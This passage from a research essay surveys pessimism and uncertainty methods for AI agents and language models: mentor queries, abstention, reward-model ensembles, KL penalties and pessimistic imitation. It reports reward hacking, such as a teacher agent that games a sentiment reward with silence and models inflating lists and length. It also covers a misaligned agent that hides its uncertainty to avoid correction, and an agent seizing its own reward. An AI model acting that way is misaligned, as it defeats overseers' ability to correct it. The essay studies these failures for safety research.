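leaving aside constants and logarithms. This is slower than T, so the average shortfall and the rate of asking both approach zero. Nobody has to reset the environment, and the comparison is with a mentor who starts in the same state as the agent and then acts alone. An agent that went through the wrong door would therefore have a large shortfall at every later step, whereas Cohen and Hutter's performance result would excuse it.

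The guarantee is weak when the state takes many numbers to describe. If we ignore the constants, the agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps if the state were a single number, and about 530,000 if it were ten. With ten numbers, the rate of asking would take about 10⁴⁴ steps to fall to 1%. The paper describes its bounds as "only barely sublinear" when the state has many numbers, and suggests that an initial dataset could improve them because the agent would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

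The agent needs exact distances, though not a posterior or the value of L. The paper compares this to requiring a perfect detector of out-of-distribution states, which doesn't exist. The distances must also reflect what matters for the decision. Two CoinRun screens that differ only in the coin's position are almost identical pixel by pixel, although the right actions may be opposite. An agent that compared pixels and had seen only one of the screens would treat the other as familiar and not ask for help. The designers have to make sure that dangerous situations count as far from safe ones, much as the designers of Cohen and Hutter's agent have to give unfamiliar dangers enough prior probability.

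### Doing nothing instead

When no mentor is available, an agent can sometimes decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has already learned a policy and sees a new input at each step. It can *abstain* for a reward of 0 or *commit* to the policy, which earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. Committing is beneficial at the origin, an input that represents the situation the agent was trained for. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about the reward it would have received by committing.

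One theorem shows that always committing on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the first input is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, distance 4 with probability 1/4, distance 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and committing earns 1 minus the distance. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the expected loss is infinite. A second theorem shows that if every input is extremely far from the origin, even a cautious agent can't find out whether committing is beneficial without risking a ruinous loss.

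Liaw and Plaut's algorithm is pessimistic about inputs outside a trusted region around the origin and always abstains on them. Inside the region, it is optimistic: it divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing does harm there. If the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, its average loss compared with the best possible choices approaches zero over time.

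The trusted region has a radius of ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. With L = 1, the agent could lose about 14 in reward from a mistake near the edge, but gain at most 1 from a success. The theorem allows such mistakes because they are small compared with the total reward available over a million steps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, so the model doesn't really describe the loss of a greenhouse. The algorithm also requires the values of L and the noise level, and an exact measurement of the distance from the origin.

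A language model working as an agent can also abandon a task. Plaut summarises *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 language models on 144 tasks that involved using software tools. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Every model attempted each task with the standard instructions, then with a sentence saying it could quit at any time, and then with detailed instructions about when it must quit. These are the average changes from the standard instructions:

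| Added instructions | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| May quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Must quit in specified situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The Gemini, Claude and GPT models improved more in safety, by 0.64 on average, though some lost more helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues used instructions instead of an uncertainty score partly because earlier work had found that language models' token probabilities contain useful information about uncertainty.

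One of the specified situations was when the model could not rule out negative consequences for any possible next action. Taken literally, this would stop a model from doing almost anything, as would a pessimism level very close to 1. But helpfulness hardly fell, so the models evidently applied the instruction more loosely.

The study lacks an important control, a prompt that tells the model to be careful without mentioning quitting. The improvement might have come from the reminder about safety rather than the option to quit. Plaut plans to add this comparison and also notes that the study used only one set of tasks.

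An agent can safely abstain or quit only if it has a safe way to do nothing. If a greenhouse agent stops on a freezing night with the heating off, the plants will die.

### Robots that offer a choice

Conformal prediction can also determine when a robot asks for help. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues have a language model propose several next actions and give each a probability. The program uses examples with known correct actions to calculate a cut-off that the correct action should pass in, say, 90% of cases. In a new situation, the robot acts if exactly one proposal passes, and otherwise asks a person.

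Suppose somebody tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the cut-off is 0.3 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl is above the cut-off, so the robot picks it up. If the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, the robot will ask more often.

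As with other uses of conformal prediction, the new situations must be exchangeable with the examples. The method suits ambiguous instructions in a familiar kitchen, but in an unfamiliar one the model may assign 0.99 confidence to the wrong action, and the robot will carry it out without asking. The CoinRun agent made the same kind of confident mistake.

### The mentor's time

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) tested several detectors on robot tasks. On one task, a detector's AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.761 when that task was missing from its training data. The best detector on unseen tasks, which had learned from failures on other tasks, scored between 0.943 and 0.978. But even an accurate detector can waste most of a mentor's time if dangerous situations are rare.

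Suppose a greenhouse agent has an even better detector, with an AUROC of 0.99, and needs help on one step in 10,000. If the scores for dangerous and ordinary steps are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that catches 95% of the dangerous steps also flags 5% of the ordinary ones. Only about one request for help in 530 is necessary. A thousand such agents, each making one decision a minute, would send about 50 requests a minute. If the designers raised the threshold until it flagged only one ordinary step in 10,000, the detector would miss about two-thirds of the dangerous ones.

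Mentors may also answer less carefully when most requests are pointless, but the theorems assume that the mentor's policy never changes. Danesh and colleagues apply the same penalty to every step of help, and acknowledge that the real burden varies with time and circumstances. Trinh and colleagues note that passing control back and forth at single steps adds a further burden.

Plaut argues that constant human supervision will become impractical as the number of AI systems grows, and that people may respond too slowly to check every action. If agents asked for help only when necessary, one person could supervise many of them, but each agent would need something safe to do while it waited for an answer. Plaut accepts that even this could become unworkable if each supervisor had too many agents, and thinks people should not deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision.

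### Agents that would rather not ask

A common objection is that a misaligned agent, one with goals its designers didn't intend, would misreport its uncertainty. If asking for help leads people to correct it, the agent has a reason not to ask.

Plaut agrees that such an agent would probably do this, but replies that asking for help is meant to be part of the training that aligns agents, not a way to catch misaligned ones after deployment. That training may continue during use. Designers should make the agent uncertain about its true objective so that it has a reason to ask. In the theoretical work, for example, the agent never observes its reward and gets feedback only by asking the mentor.

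This reply holds only if the agent is still uncertain after training. In CoinRun, the coin and the wall fit the training data equally well as goals, so an ideal reasoner would have been unsure which one to pursue. The trained agent ran to the wall. Its action probabilities barely changed when the coin was moved, so it had no uncertainty to hide.

Designers could also have a separate program call the mentor at random, whether or not the agent reports any uncertainty. This would work even with a dishonest agent, but slowly. If the program checks 1% of steps and the agent does something harmful on one step in 10,000, a check will first fall on a harmful action after about a million steps on average, by which time the agent will have taken about a hundred such actions.

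## Does pessimism work for language models?

Pessimism has helped language models mainly when a program uses a learned score to pick one answer from many. It often keeps the chosen answer from getting worse as the number of candidates grows, but it doesn't remove errors that all the scoring models share. A stricter kind of pessimism would limit a model to behaviour that people might plausibly show. It has a strong guarantee, but nobody has built it for a language model. Language models' own probabilities help predict which answers are wrong, but they don't show whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance.

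### How optimisation overshoots a learned reward

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large collection of text, which produces a *base model*, and then adjust it so that people prefer its answers. For the second stage, they usually train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. It gives each answer y a score r(y), and training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer 2 to answer 1 is

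$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_2)-r(y_1))}}$$

A program can use the scores in two main ways. *Best-of-n* draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, usually by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π is the new model, π₀ is the model before this training, and c sets the penalty for moving away from it.

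Either way, the search also finds answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As optimisation continued, scores from the smaller models kept rising, but scores from the gold model peaked and then fell. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

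### Several reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a similar set-up with five small reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. For example, four models might give one answer a score of 2 and the fifth a score of −1, while all five give a second answer a score of 1. The first answer has the higher mean (1.4 against 1), but the second has the higher minimum (1 against −1) and the higher variance-penalized score (1 against 0.68, with λ = 0.5).

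The researchers trained the five models from the same base model on the same data, varying only the order of the data and the random starting weights of the last layer. Because human raters often disagree, they also repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels wrong.

For best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's when all labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when some were wrong. The two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, did not lead to overoptimisation, but the mean did when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which clearly lowered its performance.

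Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less favourable results using human-labelled data. They trained five base models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest model size, their accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different base models each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models with the same base model agreed more, so an ensemble of them misses some of the uncertainty.

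On the summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the original language model 85.3% of the time when the selection used a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a base model, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different base models.

These ensembles used the mean, which isn't pessimistic. In general, the mean performed best or nearly best, and the minimum did worse than the other rules. Coste and colleagues' results may differ because they chose among thousands of answers, while Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64. With more answers, a large overestimate by one or two members is more likely to determine which one is chosen.

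Taking the minimum across reward models also needs care, because preferences determine only the differences between scores. One reward model might give two answers 5 and 6, and another might give them −5 and −4. Both predict the same preference, but the minimum always comes from the second model, so the first has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

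### Errors that all the reward models share

No way of combining an ensemble's scores helps when every member overrates the same thing. Eisenstein and colleagues found several examples after reinforcement learning with their most varied ensembles. In the training comparisons for a helpful assistant, about 8% of the answers contained lists, and people showed no preference for them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source.

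Ensembles seem to fail here for the same reason they fail elsewhere. The members disagree about borderline answers, but optimisation produces answers far from the training data, where they all extrapolate in the same way. For example, if all five reward models overrate lists, even the lowest of their scores for a list is too high.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalizes this. If the members' errors average out, a large enough ensemble leads to the policy that the true reward would produce. If the members share a bias, adding more of them only makes the ensemble settle more stably on the wrong policy, the one that is best under the biased average.

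Ensembles also take a lot of memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even members built from small adapters add to both, and looks for an uncertainty estimate that designers can add to a single trained reward model.

### Limiting how much selection can favour an answer

Another approach leaves the reward model alone and changes how the program selects. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start with the reason best-of-n overshoots. If the language model gives an answer with probability p, best-of-n returns it with probability at most np. The reward model's average squared error on the selected answers can therefore be up to n times its average squared error ε² on ordinary answers. The typical error grows to at most

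$$\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 0.1 for 100 answers and 1 for 10,000, which is the whole range of rewards. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also more likely that the program will choose a bad one with an inflated score.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, chooses answers with the probabilities

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\theta}{\eta}\right)$$

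where η sets the degree of pessimism and θ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The program estimates θ from a sample of answers. It then goes through the answers in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to the factor after π₀(y), until it accepts one.

Suppose a language model gives answer A half the time, answer B 49.9% of the time and answer C 0.1% of the time. Their scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 1, but C is worthless. Best-of-5,000 would return C more than 99% of the time, because C has the highest score and would almost certainly be drawn at least once. With η = 0.2, θ is about 0.35, and the new method returns C only 0.3% of the time, however many answers it draws.

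Huang and colleagues prove that with the right η, the loss compared with a good policy is roughly proportional to ε. No method can do better in general. Best-of-n, even with the ideal n, can have a loss proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, which is ten times as large when ε is 0.001. But the right η depends on the reward model's error and on how often the language model gives good answers, and designers usually know neither.

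The experiments compared the method with best-of-8,192. The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
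| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Across all the tasks, many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers tuned η but not n. They suspect the gains were small because an answer in these tests is either right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal.

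### A penalty for untypical answers

InferenceTimePessimism holds back rare answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call the method too conservative, though Block helped design it, and instead subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score.

Their method, called caution, is a form of random network distillation that uses the reward model's first layers as the target instead of a random network. A small network learns to predict the features those layers compute from typical answers, and its squared error on a new answer is the penalty. The program then picks the answer with the highest score after subtracting the penalty.

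Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter language model and the OASST reward model. They trained the penalty only on answers to GSM8K problems, but also applied it to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy reached with up to 512 answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
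|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination beat the reward model's best result and lost little accuracy as the number of answers grew. On the two unfamiliar tasks, the best method was to pick the most typical answer without using the reward model. This result is useful, but it's weaker evidence for pessimism than it seems, because a pessimistic agent should combine an estimate of value with its uncertainty, and on these tasks including the estimate of value only made the results worse.

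In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect solution near the top of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The solution also lacked the required format for the final answer, which typical answers have, so at least part of the gain may come from detecting bad formatting. A correct proof by an unusual method could also receive a large penalty.

The prediction error isn't a calibrated estimate of the reward model's error, either. A larger predictor matched the features better, reducing the prediction error from 0.242 to 0.127, but accuracy at the largest number of answers fell from 82.2% to 80.2%. This is probably because the larger predictor had also become good at predicting the features of unusual answers. The choice of features also mattered. With a random network as the target, as in ordinary random network distillation, accuracy at 512 answers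 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at the same penalty strength.

### Why imitation leaves room for inhuman behaviour

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is meant to keep a language model close to human behaviour by keeping it close to the base model, which imitates human writing. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this protection can fail even if the imitation is ideal.

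Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Training an imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small, but safety requires a small KL(agent‖people). Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. KL(people‖imitator) is then only 0.01. If an agent copies the imitator exactly, KL(agent‖imitator) is 0, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite because the agent sometimes does what people never do.

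A careful imitator has to leave some probability on such actions. If a gardener's records contain no power cut, they don't show what the gardener would do in one. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable policy and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Some of these policies match the gardener until the first power cut and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. The records contain no evidence against them. These policies correspond to the twins in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof. In the proof, a pessimistic agent avoids an action because a twin predicts disaster, but here a reward-maximising agent can use such a policy to justify an action.

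Let ξ be the Bayesian imitator, h the history so far and E an event that has just happened for the first time. Let U be the agent's measure of success, for example its total reward. For any value v below the highest achievable, the proof finds a policy π that is worth more than v and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\ \le\ K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d \quad\text{bits}$$

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises its argument, and d is a small constant. The term vξ(h) is v times the probability that the imitator assigned to the history, and one can often choose v to make this product a simple number. The right-hand side is the number of extra bits needed to turn a model of the gardener into one that switches to reward-seeking after E. If the switch takes Δ extra bits, the switching policies together keep at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the imitator's belief,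 so following them produces at most Δ bits of KL divergence over the agent's whole life.

If Δ were 100 bits, the agent would need about 69 nats of KL divergence over its lifetime (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would have that much after about 7,000 tokens. More training data hardly helps, because the bound doesn't depend on the amount of data. With more data, fewer events are unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

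Using total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. Only actions that maximise the flawed reward would become more likely, even if the base policy perfectly imitated a trusted person.

### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and the agent's reward for each reply was a sentiment score between 0 and 1. The agent also started from Mixtral, and by design it could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

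With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns fit more replies into the conversation. The agent spent much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

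In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. It rated the 10-nat agent's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 82.3% of the time.

A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent raise the probability of an event from 1 in 22,000 to 1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in a training set would include a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If so, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, although the average KL divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore monitor the total KL divergence as well as the average per token.

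The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a small KL budget can allow a switch to simple, inhuman behaviour, but not that the policies with the highest reward are simple in general. The theorem's most worrying conclusion, that an agent could take control of its own reward within its KL budget, depends on that assumption. Silence is also easy for a base model to continue, whereas a complicated plan to deceive people might require a much larger KL budget.

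### An imitator that withholds probability

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen et al. describe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a posterior over models of the person it imitates and forms a plausible set with the same rule as the guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' experiment, in which a smaller α admits more models. It then gives each action the *lowest* probability that any plausible model assigns to it:

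$$\nu_{\alpha}(a\mid h) = \min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{plausible set}} \nu(a\mid h)$$

These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person for help. If one model assigns probability 0.7 to the gardener opening the vent and 0.3 to leaving it shut, and another assigns 0.5 to each, the imitator opens it with probability 0.5, leaves it shut with probability 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.2.

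As with the guardrail, a small enough α makes it very likely that the plausible set always contains the true model. If it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any limit on an agent's KL divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the person, and any chance of taking an action the person would never take makes the divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

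The price is that the imitator has to ask for help. Cohen et al. prove a limit on how often it does so. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step t and w is the prior weight of the true model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions. The probability of asking must therefore shrink to zero, but the limit is enormous. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, it would allow the imitator to ask at every one of the first 4.8 × 10¹⁵ steps.

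In a small example, the imitator asked much less often. It learned to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's three clients, who would leave if it became clear that the recommendations didn't follow their preferences. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent who normally made the recommendations. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever left. However, the true model was among the half million, and the models were simple enough for the imitator to calculate the posterior exactly.

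No language model works this way yet, because the ideal version needs a posterior over an enormous set of programs. Cohen and colleagues call for a major industry effort to build an approximation. An ensemble might be a first step, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. That argument would be hard to make, because whole ensembles of reward models have given high scores to lists and overlong summaries.

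Long texts are a further difficulty because people can phrase the same thought in many ways, and plausible models of a writer will disagree slightly about almost every word. If the withheld probability averaged only 1% per token, the imitator would have less than a 1% chance of finishing a 500-token answer without asking for help. A practical version would probably have to apply the minimum to whole answers or their meanings. The method would also make it harder for an agent to greatly surpass people, because it discourages anything people might never do.

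### Do a model's probabilities reveal its errors?

Both remedies need an estimate of ignorance. In a language model, the easiest candidate to obtain is the probability the model gives its own answer. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested this on 15 chat-tuned models. The models answered about 21,000 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, each in two phrasings, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave the letter it chose.

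Most of the models were overconfident. Many gave their answers a probability above 0.95 when only about 60% of those answers were correct. More accurate models were no better calibrated, since the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Calibration did vary with training details. The Llama 3.1 models were much better calibrated than the Llama 3.0 models, although their accuracy was very similar.

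Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that base models, by contrast, are well calibrated, and that their calibration improves as they become more capable. Plaut concludes that later training distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it.

The evidence is that the probabilities still help to separate right answers from wrong ones. An earlier version of the study measured this in 14 models using AUROC, here the chance that a random correct answer has a higher probability than a random wrong one. AUROC was 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, and 51.8%, barely better than guessing, for Falcon 7B, the least accurate. Across the 14 models, AUROC correlated strongly with accuracy (0.83).

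A program can use a model's reported confidence to decide when the model should decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and declining scores 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above two-thirds. If a model reports 0.95 but is right 60% of the time, its reported confidence implies an average gain of 0.85 points per answer, when it actually loses 0.2. Plaut and colleagues therefore set the threshold by checking the model on 20 questions with known answers, which was enough to improve scores substantially. This correction requires test questions similar to those the model will be given in use.

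### Guessing rates

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how often models guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of such questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

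The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", but it measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not as a share of all its answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets six wrong and declines four has a rate of 60%. One that answers 40 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 48 has a rate of 20%, although it gives twice as many wrong answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

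The wide range still matters for pessimism because it shows that leading models behave very differently when they lack an answer. A high rate could mean that a model can't detect when it lacks an answer, or that its training rewarded guessing. In the second case, a better uncertainty estimate would make no difference unless developers also changed how the model used it.

### Ignorance or only low confidence?

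In language models, as in other networks, the probability of an answer mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The measures in use differ in how well they isolate the epistemic part:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among reward models | Epistemic uncertainty about the reward, except for errors the members share |
| Prediction error in the caution method | Unfamiliarity, a rough sign of epistemic uncertainty |
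| Probability withheld by the pessimistic imitator | Epistemic uncertainty about what a person would do |
| Probability of the chosen answer | Confidence, with ignorance and chance mixed together |
| Agreement among answers sampled from one model | Confidence in a meaning, with the same mixture |
| Guessing rate | How a model behaves when it can't answer correctly |

InferenceTimePessimism isn't in the table because it only limits how far selection can depart from the language model's usual behaviour, without measuring uncertainty about particular answers.

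Agreement among samples is useful for open-ended questions, where the probability of an exact sentence is a poor measure of the model's confidence. If a model is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", each wording has a probability of only a third, but the model is certain of the meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* groups sampled answers by meaning and finds that base models are well calibrated by this measure on various open-ended questions. Its theory predicts good calibration when a model can easily predict, before it starts to write, how its answers will be distributed over the possible meanings. But if a model has learned a false belief, most of its samples may repeat it, so agreement can't replace comparing models that fit the data in different ways.

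Longer answers need an estimate for each claim. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of being free of errors, and one overall number doesn't show which claim to check. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that takes 20 steps, and an early mistake can also lead it into situations its developers never tested. Plaut accepts that multiple-choice questions don't reflect such work, and the study of agents that could quit risky tasks relied on written instructions instead of probabilities. Even deciding which situations are out-of-distribution for a language model is difficult, because its training text is vast and developers seldom publish it.
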